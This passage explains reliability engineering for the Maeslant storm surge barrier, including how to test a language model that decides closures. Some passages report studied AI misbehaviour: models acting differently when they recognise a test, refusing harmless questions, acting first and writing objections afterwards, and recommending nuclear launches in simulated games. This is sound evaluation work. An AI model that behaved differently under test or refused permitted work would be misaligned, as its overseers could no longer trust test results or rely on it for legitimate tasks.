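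Suppose one storm in 1,000 is extreme, and the barrier fails in 10 percent of extreme storms and in no others. The true failure probability is then 10⁻⁴. The engineers make half of the simulated storms extreme, so they weight each failure by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 10,000 runs they would expect 5,000 extreme storms and 500 failures, which gives an estimate of 500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁴, matching the true probability. Reducing the error to 10 percent takes about 1,900 runs instead of a million.

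The estimate can be badly wrong if the engineers misjudge which storms are dangerous. Suppose the barrier also fails in one ordinary storm out of 10,000, which doubles the true failure probability. The 1,900 runs include about 950 ordinary storms, and there is a 91 percent chance that the barrier fails in none of them. In that case, the estimate will be about half the true value, and nothing in the results will indicate the error. If one such failure does occur, its weight of almost 2 will raise the estimate to about six times the true value.

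*Splitting* divides a rare event into stages that are each fairly likely. Suppose the danger is river water rising to 3.6 metres behind the closed gates. One simulated closure in ten reaches 2.4 metres, and one in ten of the runs that reach each level goes on to the next, at 2.8, 3.2 and then 3.6 metres. The chance of reaching 3.6 metres is therefore 0.1⁴, or 10⁻⁴. The program saves the state of each run that reaches 2.4 metres and starts many new runs from there, with different wind, inflow and breakdowns. It does the same at each following level, so it doesn't have to wait for a single run to pass all four.

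If the runs were independent, 3,600 at each stage, or 14,400 in total, would give a relative error of 10 percent. But runs that start from the same saved state resemble one another, so engineers need more.

Splitting only works for failures that develop gradually. Rising water passes 3.2 metres on its way to 3.6, but a programming error often appears without warning. BOS's DEW function, for example, ignored the last two entries of every forecast, and no intermediate stage would have shown that a simulation was approaching that error.

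### Searching for the likeliest failure

Engineers who want to repair a system first need to find its failures, and may not yet care how often they occur. *Adaptive stress testing* automates this search. At each step of a simulation, a search program chooses what goes wrong, for instance a gust, a broken pump or a faulty reading. It gets a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for every unlikely choice. Over many runs it learns to find the sequence x₁, x₂, ... that ends in failure and has the highest value of

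Σ log p(xₜ),

which is the most probable path to failure. With logarithms to base ten, an event with a chance of one in 1,000 has a penalty of 3, and an event with a chance of one in ten has a penalty of 1. A path that needs a one-in-1,000 pump fault and a one-in-ten forecast error therefore has a total penalty of 4. A path that needs three one-in-ten forecast errors in a row has a penalty of only 3, so it is ten times as likely, provided the errors are independent.

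Researchers developed the method for ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, to find simulated encounters in which two aircraft still came too close. Knowing the most likely path to failure helps engineers decide what to repair first and lets them dismiss a failure that requires six unrelated breakdowns in the same hour.

The result of such a search can't be used as a failure rate. If a search causes 300 floods in 1,000 runs, that doesn't mean the barrier has a PFD of 30 percent, because the program was designed to cause floods. All 300 may be variants of one sequence of events that is extremely unlikely in reality.

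The failure rate is the total probability of all the paths to failure, so it can be much higher than the probability of the most likely path. Suppose that path has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and 500 others have a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷ each. The others add 10⁻⁴, so the total is about a hundred times the probability of the most likely path. If a search finds no failures, there may be none, or the program may have searched in the wrong places.

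Similarly, the Nijmegen researchers found that DEW could leave the gates open during a surge that rises fast and falls slowly, but their search did not show how often this would happen. Engineers could estimate the frequency by running DEW on thousands of years of synthetic surges and counting the cases.

The two kinds of work can also support each other. Once a search has found a dangerous kind of storm, engineers can use importance sampling to simulate it more often than it occurs in nature, and weight the results to correct for the excess. They should still include plenty of storms that appeared harmless in the search, in case some are dangerous.

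### When the simulator is wrong

All these estimates describe the simulated world. Suppose a simulation gives BOS a PFD of 10⁻⁵, but there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator leaves out an important kind of storm. If it does, BOS's true PFD is 10 percent. The expected PFD is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001,

a hundred times the simulated figure. If the true PFD in that case were only 1 percent, the expected value would still be eleven times too high for the claim of 10⁻⁵. More runs can't fix this, because they make only the first term more precise.

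The synthetic weather has at least one plausible gap of this kind. Kroos's glossary describes a *buistoot*, the Dutch term for a sudden rise in the water of between a few decimetres and a metre when a weather front passes. A large one on top of a 2.4-metre tide could take the water well above the closing level. The weather model behind the 6,282 years divides the atmosphere into cells about 80 kilometres wide, and its winds are available only every six hours, so it would probably smooth out most of these rises. A program could handle every storm in the set without encountering a rise that leaves too little time to close the gates.

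Engineers can also make the test too easy by generating the "real" water levels with the same surge model that BOS uses for its predictions, because every forecast will then be perfect. They have to add forecast errors of a realistic size. Between 1990 and 2004, official storm forecasts for Hoek van Holland were on average 6.7 centimetres too low, with a standard deviation of 12.3 centimetres. These figures are a reasonable start, but errors in the worst storms may be larger.

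A learned component makes the problem harder. If engineers train a network on some storms from a simulator and test it on others, the test can't reveal what the simulator leaves out. A language model may also detect that a storm is simulated and behave differently than it would in a real one.

Engineers can use the few real closures to test the simulator. They can enter the conditions of January 2018 and check whether the simulated gates also start moving at about 14:41, later than planned. If the simulated barrier closes on time, the model is missing something. Adviescollege ICT-toetsing recommended expanding the test environment for the lower-level control systems into a full simulator that matches the design and the software and can reproduce unusual fault messages. Even with such a simulator, the three storm closures can confirm only that it is accurate for similar storms.

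## Test a language model that holds the decision

Simulated storms can also test a language model that decides when to close the barrier, but the tests must cover more than those for BOS. BOS receives measurements and forecasts in fixed fields, and the same data normally lead to the same decision. A language model might also read a forecaster's written warning, an email from the harbour and a note about a broken pump, and nobody can list all the messages it could receive. It may also respond differently to the same message the next time, or change its decision because of a difference in wording that no engineer would consider relevant.

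Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it and ran every task five times, but the results still varied. Possible causes include how computers round numbers and how many other requests a server is handling, so a decision to close the barrier could in principle depend on how busy the server is.

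### Fix the system and write matched cases

Engineers first have to freeze the system they are testing, including the model version, its instructions, the documents and tools it can use, and the program that turns its answer into an order. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test of questions that people find easy, had to leave out one model because the provider had withdrawn it and was redirecting its requests to a newer one. If this happened at the barrier, an untested model would be making the decision even though the operators had changed nothing.

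How long a model spends reasoning is also part of the system. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 63 percent of question groups correctly every time, and 81 percent with more reasoning.

The engineers then write pairs of cases that are worded identically except for one detail. For example, in one case the forecast for Rotterdam is 3.10 metres and the barrier should close. In the other, it is 2.80 metres and the barrier should stay open. Other pairs could differ in whether a forecast is out of date or, for reopening, whether the river has risen above the sea.

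*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 such pairs of computer tasks, like booking travel and managing files. A model that always acts or always refuses gets half of the individual tasks right but none of the pairs. Choosing at random gets at most 25 percent of the pairs right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent, and 13 of the 17 got fewer than half. Each model attempted each task only once, so the results don't show how much chance affected the scores.

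Liu and colleagues checked which commands the models issued as well as what they wrote. Some models acted first and wrote their objections afterwards, for example by cancelling a flight before identifying a contradiction in the rebooking instructions. A model at the barrier could order the gates out of their docks and then write that the closure needed more checking. A test that scored only the written answer would count this as a decision to hold.

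A model can also ask a question instead of deciding. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* that models could recognise when a request needed clarification but still tended to intervene when they already had enough information to act. A question to the barrier's team is useful if somebody answers in time, so each case needs a deadline. If the model has not ordered a necessary closure by then, the engineers should count a wrong hold.

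The same applies to a model that gives no answer. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6 percent of attempts, although the questions were harmless, and Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its output limit before answering in 2.0 percent. Either rate, if it held during storms, would alone exceed the legal limit of one failed closure in 100 for the whole barrier.

### Vary the wording and repeat every case

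The engineers next write several versions of each case that should all lead to the same decision. They can rephrase the warning, reorder the messages, give water levels in centimetres, translate everything from Dutch into English, or add an irrelevant note about a broken coffee machine. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled technical faults such as failed connections well, but many did worse when somebody rephrased their instructions.

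Running each version several times separates two kinds of error that can have the same average rate. Suppose two models each have an average error of 1 percent. The first wrongly holds in 1 percent of runs on every storm, while the second always wrongly holds on one storm in a hundred and never on the rest. If the system runs the model three times and follows the majority, the first model's error drops to 0.03 percent, but the second's stays at 1 percent. Across 18 models, Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

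A high score for consistency doesn't mean that a model is right. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the consistency of a task's outcomes as

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of successful runs. A model that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails.

Repeating the same storm also can't replace testing a variety of storms, and a few runs establish little even about a single situation. *From Detection to Action* (2026), an exploratory study of language models that respond to faults in industrial equipment, used ten runs for each fault and model. If all ten runs succeed, the model's failure rate on that fault could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

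The answer key has to be more reliable than the model. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer service test because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key. An engineer can't measure a 1 percent error rate with a key that is wrong in 2 percent of cases. At the barrier, two experts could label all the cases independently and settle their disagreements before anyone tests a model on them.

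### Report both errors and the worst case

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the first run and reporting each measure separately instead of combining them into one score. Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall score but leave safety violations out of it, because an average can hide the danger of a model that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent.

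This invented example shows what an average can hide. Two models each face 200 storms that require a closure and 200 matched tides that don't, with ten runs on each:

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong holds | 20 of 2,000 runs | 20 of 2,000 runs |
| Storms with a wrong hold | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong holds in the worst storm | 1 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
| Wrong acts | 10 of 2,000 runs | 10 of 2,000 runs |

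The models have the same averages, but model B never closes the barrier for two of the storms. Its engineers need to find out what those storms have in common and how often such storms occur.

The measured error rate in the worst case can also be higher than the true rate. If a model wrongly holds in 1 percent of runs on every storm, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one of the 200 storms will show two or more errors in ten runs, an apparent error rate of at least 20 percent. Engineers should therefore run the worst cases again and estimate their error rates from the new runs only.

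Both models closed the gates needlessly in 0.5 percent of runs, but the matched tides in those runs were all close to the closing level. The barrier has probably met only about five tides like that in 29.5 years, so the rate for those tides alone would be one needless closure in about 1,200 years. Multiplying 0.5 percent by all 705 high tides a year would give 3.5 needless closures a year, but this isn't a valid estimate because the runs included no ordinary tides. To find the total rate, the engineers also have to test the model on a large sample of ordinary tides.

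Testers should also record any probability the model gives, separately from its decision. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models can often state their uncertainty accurately but don't act on it, even when errors carry severe penalties. A model might put the chance of a dangerous tide at 5 percent and still leave the gates open, although the costs justify closing them at 1 percent. If the model's probabilities are good but its decisions are not, it would be safer to use it only for forecasting and have ordinary code apply the threshold.

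### How consistent the best models are

Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four similar ones, and each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, on four tries at the same question, and on all 16 tries at a group:

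| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries at a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

On average, these five models were right on all 16 tries for 85.8 percent of the groups. GPT-6.2 Astra did this for 92.4 percent. If its errors had been independent, the figure would have been only 70 percent, but they were concentrated on a few questions. This makes the model more consistent, but asking it again rarely corrects an error.

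Asking another model may not help either. In one group of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three versions produced 11 wrong answers in total. The researchers had checked that all four were unambiguous and required the same reasoning. Many models could likewise fail on one storm warning but handle another that looks equivalent to an engineer.

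GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate on a single try, 2.2 percent, is about twice the legal limit for the whole Maeslant barrier and 220 times BOS's target for failing to close. The comparison is rough. The error rate on ordinary questions should be lower, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Also, 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images, while a barrier model would mostly read numbers and text. But deciding when to close a storm surge barrier is harder than a test question such as counting mugs, which could make the error rate higher.

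GPT-6.2 Astra would make at least one error in 7.6 percent of groups of 16 tries. This figure is even less like a PFD, because one error is enough to fail a whole group. It is more relevant to a system that has to be right many times in a row, as BOS does with its decisions over a storm and at every high tide.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved only a little, much less than accuracy. Newer models have improved more, at least on Kelly and colleagues' questions. The share of groups a model would answer correctly on all 16 tries rose from 83 to 92 percent between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 50 to 74 percent between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Engineers therefore can't rely on an earlier version's reliability figure, whether it was good or bad.

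### Estimating errors too rare to observe

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the problem of very rare errors a general form. They wanted to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1],

where x is a random input, M(x) is the model's output, and C is 1 if the output has the unwanted property and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are storms that require a closure and the unwanted output is "hold", this is the PFD of the model's decision. Plain sampling doesn't work for very small probabilities. After 10,000 runs without an error, an engineer can't tell whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

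One approach to estimating how often a model gives an unwanted output is to search for inputs that cause it, then correct the estimate for having searched, as in importance sampling. For the rarest outputs, the search often finds no such input and the estimate is zero. Another approach uses the numbers the model calculates just before choosing a word. It splits each input's numbers into a part that favours the unwanted word and a remainder, then combines each part with the remainder from every input, so a thousand inputs give a million combinations. But this method assumes that the two parts vary independently, and it tends to overestimate rare events when they don't.

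*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) instead applies splitting, which breaks a rare event into more likely stages, to the model's internal activity. The paper estimates probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in models with one, two and four layers. Its method was usually more accurate than the older one when underestimates and overestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. At the barrier, overestimating the probability of a wrong hold leads to unnecessary work, but underestimating it could lead to a flood.

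These methods estimate the probability of a single next word in very small models. Nobody has shown that they work for a current model that writes pages of reasoning before it answers "close" or "hold".

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for larger models. For each question, they measure the probability p of the unwanted answer, even if the model never gives that answer in the test. They convert p into a score,

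s = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Among the riskiest questions, the highest score in a set of n questions grows roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

highest score ≈ a + b × ln n.

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to far more questions.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 storms has a probability of 10⁻⁶ of producing a wrong hold, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of storms, so the probability would be 0.2 percent for the riskiest of 10,000 storms and 1.7 percent for the riskiest of 100,000. A test of 1,000 storms could therefore warn of a problem even if the model closed the barrier correctly in all of them.

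Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to make Claude models give dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34 percent were too low. A safety integrity level spans a factor of ten, so the method can't confirm that a model meets BOS's target, but it could show that a model is far from meeting it.

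The PFD is an average over all storms, so the riskiest question alone doesn't determine it. Small risks can also add up without any single case looking dangerous. If the model had a 10⁻⁴ chance of closing the barrier needlessly at every high tide, the chance of at least one needless closure in 30 years would be 88 percent. Jones and colleagues can also forecast this total risk, but in all their forecasts they assume that the test questions come from the same distribution as the questions in use. They extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many questions as they had tested.

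### When the model recognises a test

Even with realistic storms, test results may not match how the model acts in use if it can tell that it is being tested. An invented officer's name, an unusually tidy message or a date on which there was no storm could reveal the test. The model might then decide more carefully than it would during a real storm, or less carefully because nothing seems to be at stake.

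Suppose a model passes 2,995 simulated storms, enough to show with 95 percent confidence that its PFD is below 1/1,000. If it recognised 90 percent of them as tests, and it behaves differently when it recognises a test, only about 299 are evidence about storms it believes are real, which is enough to support only a PFD below 1/100. If it recognised all of them, the test gives no direct evidence about real storms. Adding similar storms is inefficient because the model will recognise most of those too.

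Engineers usually can't tell which storms the model recognised as tests. They can search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing this down. Examining the inputs may be more useful. If a simple program can learn to distinguish test messages from real ones, the language model probably can too. Building the tests from real messages, including their typing errors, missing values and irrelevant chatter, makes them harder to distinguish.

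Engineers could also give the model the barrier's live data without connecting it to the gates. They would record its decision at each high tide and compare its error rate with the rate for invented tides of similar height. If the two rates clearly differ, the invented tides are a poor guide to how the model will perform in use. But this comparison would cover mostly ordinary tides. The model might classify a real storm worse than any on record as a test, because such storms would previously have existed only in simulations.

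### Simulated nuclear crises

The apparent setting can change a model's response. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether models would advise a nuclear launch. Several refused to answer the direct question, but all nine answered when Touchent presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

In the game, two invented countries compete for a resource, and only the model's side has nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds follow a script, and the model chooses an action in the tenth and last. In one scenario, the model's side holds 55 percent of the resource and the opponent holds 10 percent. The model's side will win without launching, so a launch can count as a wrong act.

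Touchent ran this scenario 30 times with each model in each of four languages. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs, and GPT-5.2 and three other models launched every time. In Japanese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never launched, although 30 runs without a launch show only that the rate is below 9.5 percent. When Touchent added an instruction to the English version to reason only in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate rose from 40 to 93 percent.

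A wrong hold can be hard to define. In another scenario, the model's side will lose unless it launches. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to launch in 10 percent of the English runs and 57 percent of the Japanese runs. These were wrong holds if a demand is any situation in which only a launch can win, but hardly anyone would want a real adviser to follow that definition.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models on thousands of variations of 151 scenarios by international relations experts, asking every question five times. For questions about escalating a crisis, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The researchers shuffled the answer options before each run, so some of the disagreement may come from the order of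 the options. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions but also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. The benchmark avoids defining correct answers, so nobody can count how often the models wrongly acted or wrongly held back.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play 21 longer crisis games against one another and themselves. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 percent of its games. GPT-5.2 did so in 17 percent of its games without a deadline but in every game with one, so a test without deadlines would have made it look far more restrained. The barrier's test storms should therefore include some that leave little time to decide.

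No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. The models may sometimes have been wrong not to concede, but Payne had no rule for when a concession was necessary. The game also sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate accidents. These replacements caused both of the all-out nuclear wars attributed to GPT-5.2, while Gemini 3 Flash chose one deliberately. A test log should therefore record the model's order separately from what the equipment did.

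None of the three experiments reproduces a real crisis, so their launch rates can't predict how often a model would recommend a launch in one. Touchent never mentioned civilians in the instructions and told the models that their leaders expected them to win, so the models may have launched because they were following the game's rules. Jensen and colleagues say their multiple-choice questions are not meant to reproduce real use, where an adviser could ask for more information or suggest consulting allies.

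Comparisons within a game are less vulnerable to this objection. Translating Touchent's scenario into Japanese changed the decision, although the strategic situation stayed the same. Engineers can make the same comparison with a simulated storm by giving the model identical forecasts in Dutch and English. If it closes the barrier in one language and leaves it open in the other, one of the decisions must be wrong, however unrealistic the storm is.

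## Add up the whole system, people included

The legal limit of one failed closure in 100 covers the system that orders the barrier to close, the pumps, dock doors and locomobiles that carry out the order, and any repairs people have to make along the way. This holds whether BOS, a neural network or a language model gives the order. To check whether the barrier meets the limit, engineers combine the failure probabilities of the parts in a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts with the failure they want to prevent and works down to the faults that could cause it.

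### Five faults in one tree

Waasdorp explains the method with an imaginary barrier that can fail for five reasons. When a storm comes, the chance is 1 percent that the pump is broken, 2 percent that hydraulic fluid has leaked away, 3 percent that debris is in the way, 1 percent that the debris sensor is broken, and 0.5 percent that the power is off.

The tree links these faults with "or" and "and". A broken pump, a leak or a power failure is enough to keep the barrier open. Debris keeps it open only if the sensor is broken as well, which has a chance of 0.03 × 0.01, or 0.0003. If the faults are independent, the barrier closes only when none of these four things happens, so its PFD is

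1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.9997 × 0.995 = 0.035.

For small probabilities, simply adding them gives almost the same answer.

A *minimal cut set* is a combination of faults that together cause the failure, with none that could be left out. This barrier has four: the pump failure, the leak, the power failure, and debris together with the broken sensor. Leaks account for 57 percent of the PFD, so better seals would reduce it a lot, while a second sensor would barely change it.

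Waasdorp's total for the five faults is 2.75 percent, down from 3.01 percent before adding the power failure, though Waasdorp describes this as a rise. An extra way to fail can't make a barrier safer. The total falls because the calculation removes the failures that the pump and sensor share, then puts back only a small part of them. A reader can spot this error in a tree with five faults, but it would be harder to spot in the Maeslant barrier's real fault tree, which fills more than 1,200 pages.

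### From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10

Mooyaart reports that soon after the barrier opened, experts at Rijkswaterstaat began to doubt that it met its designers' target of 1 in 1,000. In 2000 the agency decided to redo the analysis, which led to the 2003 estimate of about 1 in 10 by NRG, a Dutch nuclear research company.

Part of the hundredfold gap arose because NRG counted software failures task by task. Suppose a closure needs 50 tasks, each with a failure probability of 0.1 percent. If the tasks fail independently, at least one fails in 4.9 percent of closures. If they all fail in the same closures, only 0.1 percent of closures are affected. How often tasks fail together can matter as much as how reliable each one is. In the 2005 version of the tree, the two most important single faults were both labelled software dependencies.

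The designers' optimism about the safety organisation also mattered, because it affected many branches of the tree at once. If repairs take a week instead of a day, every component that breaks is out of service seven times as long. Staff who test carelessly leave faults in place throughout the barrier.

Rijkswaterstaat concluded that 1 in 1,000 was unachievable and, after a 2006 study of the dikes, adopted the looser limit of 1 in 100. To meet it, the agency formally added repairs made during a closure to the analysis and began to plan maintenance according to its effect on the failure probability. By 2008, the official estimate had fallen to 1 in 100.

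It has often been worse since then. Rijkswaterstaat added another way to control the ballast system, which fills and empties the gates, but its own reliability experts still say the analysis misses important failure modes and is too poor to validate. Waasdorp cites a 2021 internal review that called the analysis "full of mistakes", and also found faults in the fault tree with a probability of exactly 0 or 1 and no clear explanation. One person maintains the tree. Mooyaart could not reproduce the current analysis's results for a case study and had to use the 2005 version instead.

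The estimate of 1 in 100 could therefore be too high or too low. Some of its inputs are deliberately pessimistic, which raises it, but it also leaves out some failures, which lowers it, and nobody can tell which effect is larger.

### How software gets a failure probability

Each piece of software in the tree needs a failure probability, but experience provides little to base one on. Adviescollege ICT-toetsing found no incident caused by software in a twelve-year period, which would have included about 156 monthly tests and yearly closures. Even if every one of them had exercised all the software and succeeded, this would show with 95 percent confidence only that the software fails in fewer than 1.9 percent of runs, which is almost twice the limit for the whole barrier.

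Engineers therefore have to judge the software by other means. The barrier's tree still uses TDT, a 2003 method that also came from NRG. TDT puts each piece of software in a reliability class with a fixed failure probability. This is simple, but the result can jump when somebody moves a program to the next class.

Waasdorp tried this with the software that controls the dock doors, the most important cause of failure in the current tree. Moving it up one class reduced the probability of a failed closure from "0.7" to "0.56". The decimal points are probably wrong, since Waasdorp elsewhere gives the tree's result as 0.07. Both figures also leave out repairs by people, so neither is the barrier's official PFD. Wherever the decimal point belongs, reclassifying the software reduced the total by a fifth, although nobody had changed its code. A motherboard about twenty layers down in the tree then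 became the dominant fault.

Rijkswaterstaat already uses a newer method, TOPAAS, designed for storm surge barriers. It bases the probability on features such as how well the software was developed and tested. This uses more of what engineers know and lets them see which improvement would lower the probability. Waasdorp recommends TOPAAS and notes that critics consider TDT's estimates unreliable, although the cited criticism comes from the report on TOPAAS.

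TOPAAS has weaknesses too. Someone must judge how much good testing lowers the failure probability, and so few barrier programs have failed that the records can hardly confirm that judgement. Careful work can also produce the wrong behaviour. BOS's DEW function had a formal specification, but it failed to recognise some dangerous surges. Mooyaart mentions a built-in limit of 10⁻⁵, presumably the lowest failure probability TOPAAS will give any program. BOS's target for reopening is below that limit, so TOPAAS could not show that BOS meets it.

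The same problem would arise with a learned component. A class or score for how it was developed would be weak evidence of how it responds to an unusual storm, so its number in the tree would have to come mainly from tests of its decisions.

### People return as repairers

The designers automated the closure because they assumed that people make one error in every thousand complex tasks. That rate alone would have used up the barrier's entire original allowance for failure.

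That assumption may have been too optimistic about people. Waasdorp takes human error rates from THERP, a method from the American nuclear industry. In the examples, a highly trained operator misses a simple signal one time in a thousand, while an untrained operator gets a complex diagnosis wrong six times in ten.

People are more useful as repairers than these rates suggest, because their errors matter only when the machine has already failed. If a machine fails in 7 percent of closures and the team fixes nine out of ten failures, the barrier stays open in 0.7 percent of closures. A person who errs 1 time in 10 would be too unreliable as the only decision-maker, but can cut the failures of an unreliable machine by a factor of ten.

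In a fault tree, engineers can multiply the probability Pᵢ of each minimal cut set by the chance rᵢ that people don't repair it in time. The PFD is then approximately

Σ Pᵢ × rᵢ.

Suppose a team at the five-fault barrier can repair nine leaks out of ten and half of the broken pumps, but can't restore the power. The PFD drops from 3.5 to 1.2 percent. Leaks account for 16 percent of it instead of 57, and the pump and the power supply account for 41 percent each, so better seals are no longer the most useful improvement.

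The Maeslant barrier's tree doesn't show such shifts, because Rijkswaterstaat adds the repairs afterwards with a separate model called OPSCHEP. Waasdorp recommends building the repairs into the tree. Otherwise engineers may spend money on a fault that the team can easily fix, and overlook one that it can't.

The designers automated the barrier because they distrusted people, but it can now meet its legal limit only with a repair team's help. To reduce the PFD from 0.07 before repairs to the limit of 0.01, the team must rescue six out of every seven failed closures. It has to notice the fault, find the cause, and have the parts and enough time. The storm may also hinder the repairs. If one machine failure in ten came with conditions that kept the team from working, such as a power cut or a flooded building, even a perfect team would leave a PFD of 0.007.

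More time would make repairs more likely to succeed. For the 2005 analysis, Mooyaart asked five experts to choose the best improvements from a checklist of 85. Repairing software failures came first. Jacking up the ball joint (the huge bearing on which each gate turns) earlier in the closure came third, presumably because the team would then discover a fault sooner. The top five together would have cut the PFD to about a third, from 4 percent without repairs to a little over 1 percent.

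### Veto, repair and takeover

"A human in the loop" can mean a person who cancels orders, one who repairs equipment, or one who takes over the decision. These roles affect the two errors differently:

| Role | Wrong holds | Wrong acts |
|---|---|---|
| Veto: a person can cancel an order to act | More, if the person cancels a necessary order | Fewer |
| Repair: a person fixes equipment that isn't carrying out an order | Fewer, if the fault is in the equipment | Slightly more, because needless orders succeed too |
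| Takeover: a person decides and operates the equipment | Fewer if the person corrects a mistake, more if the person makes one | Fewer or more, for the same reasons |

Suppose a barrier has a PFD of 1 percent and the earlier rate of 0.7 needless closures a year. A supervisor reviews every order to close, and cancels 90 percent of the needless ones but also 1 percent of the necessary ones. Needless closures drop to about one every 14 years, while the PFD doubles to 2 percent. With the earlier losses of 10 units for a wrong act and 1,000 for a wrong hold, and one demand every ten years, the expected yearly loss falls from 8 units to 2.7.

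The veto is worthwhile in this example, even though it would break the Maeslant barrier's legal limit, which covers only wrong holds. The real barrier seems never to have closed needlessly, so a veto there would prevent little and could still stop a necessary closure. Patriot did fire wrongly in 2003, so its commanders had good reason to require a second look before firing.

If BOS wrongly decides to leave the gates open, a repairer can't correct it, because there is no order to carry out and nothing appears broken. Somebody has to take over from BOS. But if the team could do so at any of the 705 high tides a year and wrongly closed the gates at one in 10,000, it would cause 0.07 needless closures a year, most of the limit of 0.1 from the earlier example. Engineers can reduce this risk by allowing a takeover only in defined circumstances, such as when the official forecast is near the closing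 level or BOS has stopped responding.

A takeover also needs equipment that still works after the computer has failed. Rijkswaterstaat's *BESW 2030* (2025), which describes the plan to replace the barrier's control system, says that the screens in BesW only give information and that staff intervene with a panel of buttons. If the buttons work through the same industrial controllers as the automatic closure, a fault in those controllers could disable both. An analyst who counted the panel as an independent backup would then underestimate the PFD.

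Training affects all three roles, and it is difficult when demands are rare. A team that closes the gates for a real storm once in 16 years can't learn much from storms. It needs exercises with planted faults and a record of how often it fixes them. Waasdorp found that the success rates for repairs at the barrier rest on assumptions, and that there are no systematic records of how the operators perform.

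### What the official analysis leaves out

Waasdorp's thesis tried to identify what else is missing from the official analysis and to estimate how much it matters. Waasdorp listed 58 possible events by going through the barrier's parts, ways in which each step could deviate from the plan, external hazards and "what if" questions. The next step removed events that seemed far less likely than 1 in 100 per closure, or that a thesis could not quantify. Three kinds remained:

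- events that nobody has thought of or that the analysis underestimates
- the ageing of components, which changes their failure rates
- repairs by people whose success rates nobody has verified

According to the thesis, including such events could raise the barrier's failure probability tenfold or cut it by up to half. This range depends heavily on how Waasdorp calculated it.

For the unknown events, Waasdorp asked nine experts to name omissions and estimate the percentage by which each would increase the failure probability. Four took part, and their answers varied widely. One thought storm conditions could double the failure probability, while another gave negative figures for human decisions, meaning that people make the barrier safer. On average, an event on the combined list raised the failure probability by 5 percent, with a range of 1.4 to 13 percent.

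Starting from a PFD of 1 percent, a single average event would raise it to 1.05 percent. Waasdorp then combined all the events and got 31 to 34 percent, but this result comes mainly from a flaw in the formula:

PFD = 1 − ∏ [1 − 0.01 × (1 + δᵢ)],

where δᵢ is the increase from event i and ∏ means multiplying the terms for all events. Each term contains the barrier's entire 1 percent, so the formula counts it again for every event. The published results fit a list of about 36 events. Even if the experts had said that none of the 36 made any difference, the formula would have given 30 percent.

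Adding the increases to the 1 percent once gives a PFD of about 2.8 percent, with a range of 1.5 to 5.7 percent. This would still break the legal limit, but the estimate is probably too high because several events overlap. For example, the experts listed incomplete data, forgotten lessons and outdated assumptions separately.

Waasdorp also entered the average increase of 5 percent into the real fault tree as a new fault with a probability of 0.05, which raised the tree's result from 0.07 to 0.12. But the increase was relative, so applied to a PFD of 1 percent it adds only 0.0005, a hundredth of the probability entered.

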